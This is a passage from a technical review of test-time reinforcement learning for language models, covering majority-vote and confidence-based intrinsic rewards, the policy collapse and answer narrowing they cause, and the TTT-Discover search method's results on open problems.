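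Real runs show signs of the same thing. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, its accuracy held up, which they attribute to the small size of the test set, but it ended up giving a single response to nearly every question. Wang and colleagues' scores suggest a similar outcome. They averaged 32 responses to each AIME question, and five of the eight TTRL runs that didn't break down ended on an exact multiple of one thirtieth, such as 3.3% or 16.7%. One would expect such scores if the model answered each question correctly either all 32 times or never. None of the ten scores from untrained models was such a multiple.

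*From the Inside Out* (2026) finds that on AIME 2024 the majority answer's share grows significantly faster with majority-vote labels than with true labels. The paper therefore disputes the favourable reading of Lucky Hits and argues that this rapid move toward agreement limits what the model learns.

### Tracking individual problems

The most detailed account of which answers disappear comes from Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three models with TTRL and recorded the share of correct responses to each problem, averaged over the first three checkpoints and again over the last five. Across AIME 2025 and MATH-500, the main groups were:

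| Group | Correct at the start | Correct at the end | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already solved | at least 70% | at least 60% | 44.5% |
| Degraded | at least 50% | more than 20 points lower | 21.6% |
| Learned | under 15% | at least 50% | 0.7% |

The remaining problems stayed unsolved or began with middling accuracy. Lin and colleagues conclude that TTRL mostly sharpens answers the model could already find, and that it corrupts the model's answers to 31 problems for every one it teaches the model to solve.

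The 31-to-1 ratio overstates the harm because the two groups have different thresholds. A problem whose accuracy rises from 20% to 90% doesn't count as learned, since it started above 15%, while one that falls from 75% to 54% counts as degraded even though most responses are still correct. Still, accuracy on the degraded problems in MATH-500 fell by an average of 63 points with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 57 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

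Stronger models degraded on fewer problems. On MATH-500, the Llama model degraded on 53.8% of problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 13.8%, and Qwen3-4B, which had already solved most of the problems, on 0.8%. The Llama figure needs caution because the sizes of the groups and their average changes imply that at most about 32% of the model's final responses were correct, yet Lin and colleagues report that pass@1 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two measurements may come from different checkpoints or sampling settings.

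To see when correct answers disappear, Lin and colleagues looked at the problems that degraded or were wrong throughout. With the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes on these problems and almost none in the final third of training. Some decline was inevitable because they had selected problems that ended badly. It is more telling that degraded problems rarely recovered.

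The "Correct-Answer Extinction Window" is the early period when the correct answer can still win. The warning sign is the flip rate, which measures how often a problem's majority answer changes from one step to the next and can be computed without knowing the correct answers. A high flip rate means that several answers are still competing, and a sudden fall means that one has taken over. In the Llama run, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it fell. The window lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and closed sooner on AIME.

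### Intervening before the correct answer disappears

Lin and colleagues propose TTRL-Guard, which adds three rules to TTRL:

- While a problem's majority answer keeps changing, its updates count for less. (The weight has to apply to the loss, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel any factor common to all the rewards in a group.)
- During the same period, a losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes also earns a small reward.
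- Once a contested problem has settled on one answer, the algorithm skips most of its updates, up to a quarter of all problems per step.

TTRL-Guard raised average pass@1 across four mathematics benchmarks from TTRL's 24.1% to 29.2% with the Llama model, from 42.3% to 45.5% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 57.6% to 59.7% with Qwen3-4B. The largest relative gain highlighted in the paper, 54% on AIME 2025, is a rise from 15.6% to 24.1%, or about two and a half more questions out of 30.

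The effect on individual problems was larger. With the Llama model on MATH-500, the share of problems that lost accuracy, including milder declines, fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. But the share of learned problems only rose from 0.2% to 0.8%, so the method mainly protects what the model could already do. It also needs the correct answer to still get votes. Lin and colleagues say it works best when the untrained model is right 30% to 70% of the time, and that its settings may need retuning for each dataset.

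### Why wrong votes do less harm in large batches

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, report that training on majority votes can correct a model's majority answer even on questions where it starts out wrong. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes with 256 questions per step, then tested it on questions outside the training set. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

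Their explanation is that all questions share the same weights. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own gradient. The errors from wrong votes pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled, while the gradients from true labels shared a direction. In the first training batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but by a first-order estimate the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. This would also explain how TTRL can beat the untrained model's majority vote, since what the model learns from one question can correct its answer to another.

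True labels still produced a better model than vote labels. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote labels and to 84.5% with true labels. Wilson and colleagues also warn that errors may build up when training repeats the same questions.

Test-time adaptation does that, usually with few questions. Wilson and colleagues found that the shared direction began to dominate at roughly 40 to 50 questions per batch. Lin and colleagues used batches of eight and went through the same test set 30 or 60 times, which may explain much of the difference between the two results. When a model adapts to a single problem, there are no other questions to cancel out a wrong vote.

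### Answers of medium frequency

Another way to limit the damage is to ignore the least reliable votes. Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 64 answers to each question and found that frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, but answers of medium frequency could be either. On 933 past AIME questions, the unreliable range was about 5 to 45 appearances.

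GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the problem worse because it enlarges the advantages of a winning answer with few votes. The least trustworthy labels therefore produce the largest update per response. When Yu and colleagues removed this normalisation, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500.

Their full method, Debiased and Denoised Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (DDRL), starts with a filter. It keeps 32 of 64 responses, up to 16 with the winning answer and the rest with the rarest answers. Suppose a wrong answer wins with 20 votes, the correct one has 15, and the other 29 responses are scattered. The filter leaves out the correct answer, so it isn't penalized directly. But the wrong answer is still rewarded, and as its probability rises, the correct answer's probability falls. If the correct answer is among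 the rarest, the filter keeps it and it is penalized.

DDRL then gives every winning response an advantage of +1 and every other selected response −1. After the reinforcement learning, it samples 128 new responses per question and fine-tunes the model on some of those that match the majority. Average pass@1 over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 changed as each part was added:

| Model | TTRL | With the filter | With fixed advantages too | With fine-tuning too |
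|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.9 | 46.1 | 47.0 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.3 | 38.7 | 39.7 | 39.8 |

The filter clearly helped only the Llama model. Most of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B came from the final fine-tuning, which trains the model to agree more closely with its own majority. All these scores are for single answers, so they don't show whether the trained models could still produce the correct minority answers that the filter had spared.

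## Rewarding the model's own confidence

A majority vote needs short final answers that a program can compare, which rules out most code and proofs. Confidence can be measured for any text, because a language model already computes a probability for every possible next token. A confidence reward is also dense and intrinsic, the combination that Riaz and colleagues say test-time adaptation lacks. But it pushes the model towards outputs to which it already assigns high probability, so the kind of signal they call for can itself narrow the range of outputs.

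### Four measures of confidence

Let $p_t$ be the model's probability distribution over the next token at position $t$, $y_t$ the token it actually writes there, and $N$ the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, compare four rewards, each of which averages a score over all the positions in a response:

| Reward | Score at position $t$ |
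|---|---|
| Negative token entropy | $\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$ |
| Negative trajectory entropy | $\log p_t(y_t)$ |
| Self-certainty | $-\log N-\frac{1}{N}\sum_v \log p_t(v)$ |
| Probability disparity | $p_t(\text{likeliest token}) - p_t(\text{runner-up})$ |

Self-certainty is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to $p_t$. (Jin, Zhao and colleagues print its expansion with the signs reversed, which would make it fall as confidence rises.) As *PRISM* (2026) points out, entropy compares the same two distributions in the opposite order. The order matters, as three distributions over a vocabulary of four tokens show, using natural logarithms:

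| Probabilities | Negative token entropy | Self-certainty | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.87 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.17 | 2.08 | 0.96 |
| 0.50, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | −0.71 | 2.42 | 0.00 |

The bottom row splits probability almost evenly between two tokens, yet it has the highest self-certainty. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it mostly measures how little probability the model assigns to the unlikely ones.

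The trajectory score depends on the token the model writes. With the probabilities in the top row, it is −0.36 for the most likely token and −3.00 for either of the 5% tokens. Its average over many samples equals the negative token entropy, but within a group it gives the highest scores to the rollouts with the most predictable wording.

All four rewards practically eliminate equal-reward groups, since two rollouts hardly ever have exactly the same average confidence. When eight programs all fail, the model still gets an update, which reinforces the failures it wrote most confidently. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, tiny differences in confidence produce advantages as large as those from big differences.

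### Why the policy sharpens

In the main theoretical account, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue that intrinsic rewards sharpen the distribution a model starts with. Their derivation uses the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, which weights each response's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward. Under a majority-vote reward, each full round of optimisation multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, so its probability approaches 1.

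The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes progress. He and colleagues tested these assumptions by training on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer stayed the same on all four problems, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

With trajectory entropy, the reward for a response of $T$ tokens is $\log \pi(y)/T$, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the whole response. The best policy after one round is then

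$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\ \propto\ \pi(y)^{\,1+1/(\beta T)}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.005 and responses have 1,000 tokens, the exponent is 1.2. A response that was ten times as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely after one round, 28 times after two and about 1.5 million times after ten. A real update makes only part of this change, but it still favors the likelier response, whether or not that response is correct.

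With a confidence reward, a KL penalty no longer preserves the balance between two correct methods, because the more likely response also gets a higher reward. But the effect on methods is weaker than the effect on individual responses. If the model uses coordinates ten times as often as triangles but writes both arguments equally fluently, the reward for a 1,000-token response using triangles is only 0.0023 per token lower, and small differences in wording can change the reward by more than that.

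He et al. say that all intrinsic methods sharpen the initial distribution, but their theory does not cover all of them. For confidence rewards they give only a proof sketch, which omits self-certainty. The self-certainty score at a position does not depend on which token the model wrote there, so a more probable response does not necessarily earn a higher reward.

### Early gains and later collapse

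He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. With the majority-vote reward, accuracy on separate tests at first matched or beat what training with true labels achieved, then fell while the reward kept rising. Changing the training settings mainly changed when the model collapsed. With 32 rollouts per problem it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220, but with eight or fewer it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. A KL penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings and kept training, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* likewise finds that a higher sampling temperature changes how fast a policy collapses but not whether it does.

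Confidence rewards failed in ways that followed from their formulas. One variant rewards the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short responses. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but rewards repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Under both entropy rewards, the model padded its responses with repetitive text.

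Self-certainty was the most stable signal in these runs. It did not collapse within one pass through the data, but it didn't improve the model much either. It did collapse when Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, used it to train Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first, then fell to zero while self-certainty kept rising. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) reports a milder failure in a run with 100 training examples. Accuracy rose steadily but levelled off, and the run ended with the highest self-certainty and the lowest accuracy of all the settings compared.

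### Stable accuracy on a small test set

He et al. consider test-time adaptation a safe use of intrinsic rewards because it usually involves few problems. They trained the same model on the 40 AMC problems from 2023 (AMC23) and on DAPO-17k, both with 40 problems per step and a majority-vote reward. On AMC23, accuracy rose and then stayed level, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. On DAPO-17k, accuracy rose and then fell, as before. In 600-step runs on random subsets of DAPO-17k, training stayed stable with 32 and 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more.

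Their explanation is that a model can fit a small set by adjusting its answers to those particular problems, without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the policy had a KL divergence of only 0.057 from the original model. With 512 problems, the divergence was about twice as large.

Another possible reason is that training on a small set can soon stop by itself, because once all the model's responses to each problem agree, they receive equal rewards. The run with 32 problems quickly reached near-total agreement.

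Accuracy can therefore stay stable while the range of the model's answers narrows severely. Suppose that after training, the model always gives the correct answer to 18 of the 40 AMC23 problems and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 22. Accuracy is then 45% at every later checkpoint, which looks like a healthy plateau. But pass@32 is also 45%, even if the untrained model could solve 30 of the problems (75%) at least once in 32 attempts.

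He and colleagues produced an extreme case of this. They picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps of training, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, and more of the responses agreed with it. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC23 still rose, by a few points at most. They take this as evidence of safety, and it is reassuring about the model's general ability. But if the goal is to solve those 32 problems, the training failed on all of them.

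But sharpening alone can't explain TTRL's gains, because TTRL can beat the untrained model's majority vote. The theorem treats each problem separately, so it leaves out gains that carry over from one problem to another.

### Confidence rewards for code

Jin, Zhao and colleagues tested the four confidence rewards on programming, where voting is difficult because two correct programs can look very different. They trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 problems and used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, to compare the results with GRPO using real test cases.

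The token-entropy reward did best early on, reaching 16.6% accuracy at step 30, compared with 15.4% for GRPO at step 100. None of the confidence rewards kept its gains, and self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Other measurements show what happened to the responses:

| | Step 10, confidence rewards | Step 100, confidence rewards | Step 100, GRPO with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
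| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

Words associated with reasoning also became less than half as frequent. In some longer runs, training with the entropy and disparity rewards led to the other extreme, with responses of about 8,000 tokens, close to the length limit, and almost no entropy.

The model also stopped solving some problems it had solved earlier. Under the disparity reward, it solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (76.7%) at least once in 32 attempts at step 80, but only 18 (60.0%) at step 105. Switching to real test cases afterwards repaired some of the damage, depending on when the switch came. After 50 steps of self-certainty training, 40 steps of GRPO brought accuracy to 15.1%, about the same as GRPO from scratch. After 105 steps of self-certainty training, 40 steps of GRPO brought it to only 12.0%. Models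 trained on token entropy recovered better, reaching 14.8% even when the switch came at step 105.

In the test-time runs, Jin, Zhao and colleagues trained directly on 279 LiveCodeBench problems without using the problems' tests. The decline came later than in the main runs. Response length did not drop until about step 70. At step 50, the model trained on trajectory entropy solved 80% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 32 attempts, but its performance then fell. Accuracy on the 279 training problems dropped from 16% to 10% with the self-certainty reward and stayed fairly steady at 14% with token entropy. The disparity reward led to heavy repetition, with a repetition ratio of 0.18, compared with less than 0.05 for the other rewards. Pass@8 fell under all four rewards, so drawing more samples didn't make up for the loss.

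These results are evidence against the idea that a small test set makes intrinsic rewards safe. The set of 279 problems falls between the sizes that He and colleagues found stable and unstable, but the reward was different too. A voting reward depends only on the final answer, and its gradient disappears once all the responses agree. A confidence reward still varies between responses at that point, so training can keep reducing their length and variety. The number of passes over the data may also matter. Jin, Zhao and colleagues report three passes, but 136 steps at their stated batch size of 64 would be about 31.

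### When confidence is a useful guide

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, gives two conditions under which minimising entropy can help. The model must already assign useful probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the target problems. Many models meet the second condition on ordinary mathematics before any entropy minimisation. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) found that correct solutions had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones from the first steps of reasoning, in every model it tested.

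He et al. trained on 25 individual mathematics problems, one run per problem, with trajectory entropy as the reward. In 22 runs, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. In two runs a wrong answer became right, and in both the most confident of the eight rollouts was usually correct. In one run a right answer became wrong. Confidence training on a single hard problem is therefore unlikely to help when the model's most likely answer is wrong, unless its most confident attempts are better than its typical ones.

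To measure how well a model's preferences suit this kind of training, He and colleagues propose the Model Collapse Step. It is the step of majority-vote training at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that true labels would give. The threshold is very strict. Lucky Hits count as matches, so the share can fall below 1% only when nearly every response gives the same wrong answer as the rest of its group. He and colleagues compared this step with the improvement each model made when they trained it with true labels:

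| Model | Model Collapse Step | Gain on AIME 2024 with true labels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 |

The two columns rank the models in the same order, but there are only seven models, and five belong to the Qwen family. The gap between pass@256 and pass@1, which requires no training, also ranks them fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. He and colleagues say that the Model Collapse Step needs no labels, but this seems to conflict with its definition, because checking whether a reward is accurate requires knowing the correct answer.

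A stronger model can benefit from confidence rewards for longer. When Jin, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with self-certainty as the reward, it reached 41.5% on the main LiveCodeBench set, compared with 34.6% for GRPO with real tests, and it kept its lead until the run ended at step 105. On a newer set of problems, the two methods were level. But with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a longer response limit, random rewards gave better results than any of the four confidence rewards on both the main LiveCodeBench set and AIME 2024.

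Confidence may match correctness well at first, but the match can weaken during training. In the code runs, confidence rose for both right and wrong programs, which shrank the gap between them. Training on correctness doesn't always prevent this. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked entropy at the most important tokens during training with a pass/fail reward and found that it fell faster in wrong rollouts, until the model was more confident in its wrong decisions than in its right ones.

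Lu and colleagues designed SIF to make the confidence signal harder to exploit. It sorts the token confidences within each response from highest to lowest and compares responses at several points along that ranking. A response earns a reward of 1 only if it beats at least three quarters of the others in its group, so extreme confidence in a few places is no longer enough. SIF skips groups in which all rewards are equal. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy over 12 benchmarks rose from 24.0% to 39.2% by the end of training, above the 36.1% that GRPO reached with true labels. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it rose only from 24.7% to 26.2%, a smaller gain than with TTRL. In test-time runs of 80 steps, the gains lasted to the final checkpoint, even with four rollouts per problem.

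## Searching for one best solution to a single problem

On many open problems, a program can measure how good an attempt is, for example by timing a kernel (a program for a graphics processor) or calculating the bound that a mathematical construction proves. Training therefore doesn't need a majority vote or a confidence score. The aim is also different, because only the best attempt counts.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as a solution with a higher reward than the best one known. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward because people will use the trained policy repeatedly. A policy searching for a discovery only has to work on one problem, and its average reward can be very low as long as it beats the best known solution once. The average is also a poor guide to whether a policy will make a discovery. For example, cutting the running time of the best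 known kernel from 2,000 to 1,900 microseconds might require a breakthrough, but it would raise the reward by only about 5% if the reward is the inverse of the running time.

### A higher average without a better maximum

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, applied plain GRPO to two problems of this kind. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, proposed ideas for improving a training program, and an automated system turned each idea into code and ran it. One task was to train a small language model to the lowest loss in 25 minutes, and the reward was the inverse of the loss. The other was to improve GRPO itself on mathematics problems, and the reward was accuracy. An idea scored zero if its code failed to run. All rollouts for a task used the same prompt, in groups of 128 for the language-model task and 256 for the mathematics task.

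The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 on the language-model task and from 0.253 to 0.343 on the mathematics task, but the best reward in each round only fluctuated. On the language-model task, the model increasingly proposed two simple changes, swapping one normalisation layer for another and averaging the weights of several checkpoints. These made up 51 of its 128 ideas before training and 119 of 128 at the end.

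The model's reasoning also became shorter. Si and colleagues found that ideas with long reasoning were less likely to run, and they suspect that training favoured short reasoning because it led to simpler ideas. The zero rewards for failed runs may explain most of this. The unmodified language-model program has a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of about 0.307. If every idea that ran had scored 0.307, the rise in average reward from 0.194 to 0.246 would mean that the share of working ideas rose from 63% to 80%. Fewer failures could therefore account for the whole improvement.

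They tried three fixes on the mathematics task and stopped each one early because none brought a clear gain. Adding earlier ideas to the prompt made no significant difference. A length bonus stopped the reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward didn't rise. A penalty for resembling the previous round's ideas kept the similarity between rounds steady, but the reward was not markedly higher than without it. The penalty measured token overlap, so rewording an old idea could also have reduced it.

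### Weighting attempts by the exponential of their reward

TTT-Discover changes the objective. For attempts $a$ that start from an earlier solution $s$, it maximises

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\big]$$

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this the entropic objective, although it does not reward entropy in the policy's output. When $\beta$ is close to zero, maximising the objective amounts to maximising the average reward. As $\beta$ grows, the highest rewards count for more, until only the maximum matters.

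Suppose a safe method always scores 0.6, while a risky one scores 1 in 5% of attempts and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 5$, a score of 1 contributes $e^5 \approx 148$ and a score of 0 contributes 1, so the risky method's expectation is 0.05 × 148 + 0.95 ≈ 8.4, and its logarithm is about 2.12. With $\beta = 10$, a score of 1 contributes about 22,026, and the logarithm is about 7.01.

| | Average reward | Objective at β = 5 | Objective at β = 10 |
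|---|---|---|---|
| Safe method | 0.60 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Risky method | 0.05 | 2.12 | 7.01 |

The safe method ranks higher at $\beta = 5$ and the risky one at $\beta = 10$, and the ranking switches at about $\beta = 7.5$. The safe method's average reward is twelve times the risky method's.

In the update, each attempt gets a weight

$$w(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s,a)}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\big]}$$

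and its advantage is $w - 1$, minus a KL penalty. If the policy uses the safe method in 90% of attempts and the risky one in 10%, then at $\beta = 10$ a safe attempt has an advantage of −0.15 before the penalty, a failed risky attempt −1.00, and a successful risky attempt +45.5. The risky method averages +1.33 and becomes more common. At $\beta = 5$ it averages −0.56 and becomes rarer.

A success can receive this weight only if the policy samples it. Successful risky attempts are only 0.5% of this policy's output, so 73% of groups of 64 attempts contain none, and in those groups the risky method can only lose probability. The entropic objective also does not help when all rewards in a group are equal, because every weight is then 1 and every advantage is zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say their method works only with continuous rewards, and they name sparse and pass/fail rewards as the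 most important problem still to solve.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had earlier used the same objective for ordinary training in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. They tested it on a toy problem with 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The best action earned 1.0, but the policy started out concentrated on one that earned 0.6. The policy's reward stayed at 0.6 when $\beta$ was below 4 and reached 1.0 when $\beta$ was 4 or above. On mathematics problems, they report that the objective raised language models' pass@k while pass@1 stayed level or improved.

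Jiang and colleagues also prove that the ordinary policy gradient can make the best action less likely. For example, suppose the best action earns 1 and has a probability of 1%, a second earns 0.6 and has 60%, and a third earns nothing and has 39%. The average reward is 0.37, so the best action's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.63 ≈ 0.006 and the second's at 0.60 × 0.23 = 0.138. The second rises so much faster that the best action loses probability. They say a large enough $\beta$ always prevents this. But their proof uses the exact gradient, which takes every action into account, whereas a group of rollouts covers only the methods the model happened to try.

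### Setting β for each group

A fixed $\beta$ is hard to choose. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a large value made training unstable early on, when a few rollouts were far better than the rest, while a small value left almost no advantage later, when improvements had become tiny. TTT-Discover therefore computes a separate $\beta$ for each group. It treats each rollout's share of the total weight as a probability, $q_n = e^{\beta r_n} / \sum_m e^{\beta r_m}$, and raises $\beta$ until the KL divergence between these shares and an even split reaches $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Spreading all the weight evenly over half the group would give this divergence. In a group of 64, the limit holds any single rollout to at most about 31% of the weight.

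If 63 rollouts score 0.60 and one scores 1.00, $\beta$ is 8.4. If the best one scores only 0.61, $\beta$ is 336. The advantages are the same in both cases, about +28 for the best rollout and −0.3 for each of the others.

This preserves the learning signal late in a run, but because only relative differences within the group count, a rollout that scores far above its group is reinforced no more than one that scores slightly above it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has the same effect. The adaptive objective still favours the top of each group, but the size of a breakthrough no longer influences the update in the way the fixed-$\beta$ formula suggests.

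### Choosing a solution to start from

If every attempt starts from nothing, a solution can only be as complex as one response allows. TTT-Discover therefore puts a solution from its archive in the prompt, so that an attempt can build on it. To choose the starting point, it uses a version of PUCT, a rule known from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. Each solution $s$ in the archive gets the score

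$$Q(s) + c\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

$Q(s)$ is the reward of the best solution the model has produced from $s$, or the reward of $s$ itself if no attempt has started there. $P(s)$ is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive. $T$ is the number of starting points used so far, and $n(s)$ is the number of times $s$ or one of its descendants has been a starting point. $c$ is 1, and $R_{\max}-R_{\min}$ is the range of rewards in the archive.

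Suppose an archive holds three solutions with rewards of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50. The 0.90 solution has been the starting point 15 times without producing a better one, and the other two have never been used. Their selection scores are 0.95, 1.33 and 0.77, so the next attempts start from the 0.80 solution. If its best descendant also has a reward of 0.80, the 0.90 solution has the highest score again after three more rounds, ignoring any new solutions added to the archive in the meantime.

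TTT-Discover uses the maximum value among descendants, whereas AlphaZero uses the average value of the positions that follow a move, because one excellent descendant is enough. Whenever the model expands a descendant, TTT-Discover also lowers the scores of all of its ancestors, and it never uses two members of the same line of descent in one training step. Each step therefore explores eight separate lines, with 64 rollouts from each.

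### Results on open problems

A run consists of 50 steps of 512 rollouts, 25,600 in all. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, trained a LoRA adapter of rank 32 with one gradient step per batch, and put the cost at about $500 per problem. As a baseline, they drew the same number of independent samples from the untrained model and kept the best one. Their results from January 2026 include:

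| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix kernel on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
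| Programming contest, geometry (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher) | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The kernel result is the most striking because it beat the best human entry by 15%. The same search also produced a kernel twice as fast as the best human entry on the older A100 chip, even though speed on that chip was not part of the training reward. Other margins are thin. The contest program scored 65 points more than the human winner, but the search started from an existing AI program that would already have placed fifth. On Erdős' problem, a question in number theory from 1955, plain sampling without any training also beat the earlier record. In a second kernel competition, the search did not significantly improve on the best human entry.

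In *EVOLUTION FINE-TUNING*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source reproduction of the method with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. It came close to what Yuksekgonul and colleagues got with the same model on Erdős' problem (0.380956 against 0.380932) and matched their results on packing circles into a square.

### What each component adds

Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the H100 kernel search with components removed or replaced to see which ones mattered. Every version had the same sampling budget. The times come from their own test setup, so they differ slightly from the contest's.

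| Training objective | Starting point | Best kernel, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive β | PUCT | 1,203 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Usually the best so far | 1,329 |
| Entropic, β fixed at 2 | PUCT | 1,484 |
| Average reward | PUCT | 1,986 |
| No training | PUCT | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | From scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| No training (best of 25,600) | From scratch | 5,352 |

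The archive made the largest difference. Building on earlier solutions cut the time from 5,352 to 2,061 microseconds without training, but training barely helped under either objective when there was no archive. Plain reinforcement learning finished within half a percent of independent sampling. This fits what Si and colleagues saw, where the maximum stayed flat when every rollout used the same fixed prompt.

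Training helped once the archive was in place, but how much it helped depended heavily on the objective. Maximising the average reward took only 75 microseconds off the untrained model's result, while the adaptive entropic objective took off 858. Without the entropic objective, TTT-Discover would not have beaten the human record of 1,371 microseconds. The choice of PUCT mattered less on this problem. Replacing it with a rule that usually started from the best solution so far also beat the record, helped by a lucky early kernel, though lack of exploration had been a bigger problem in early experiments on other tasks.

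These figures come from one problem, with no repeated runs to show how much luck contributed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also note that more tuning might improve the weaker versions. Still, the gap between 1,986 and 1,203 is large, and it bears on the claim that adaptation needs dense intrinsic signals. Every version in the table received one external score per rollout. Changing how the update used those scores and where the attempts began was enough to turn a search that barely improved into one that set a record.

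However, the table does not measure the variety of solutions. A search can find an excellent kernel even after it has stopped exploring all other approaches, and Riaz and colleagues measured a loss of solution families in TTT-Discover's runs.

### How an early leader can take over

The exponential weights can themselves cause narrowing, because they give the most weight to whichever method currently scores highest. Suppose that 20% of the rollouts from one starting point use method A, which scores 0.70, and 2% use method B, which scores 0.65. The other 78% score 0.50. The adaptive rule sets $\beta$ at about 12.6, and the advantages are +2.66 for A and +0.95 for B. As in the ordinary policy gradient, each advantage is multiplied by how often the policy uses the method, so the update to A's logit is 28 times as large as the update to B's. It would be 15 times as large if the objective were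 the average reward.

When A has grown to 40% and B is still at 2%, the rule sets $\beta$ at about 17.5 and B's advantage drops to −0.02. Training now makes B rarer, although B is still much better than most of the other attempts. With the average reward, B's advantage would stay positive until A reached about 74%. B's current score doesn't show whether a few rounds of refinement could have raised it to 0.90.

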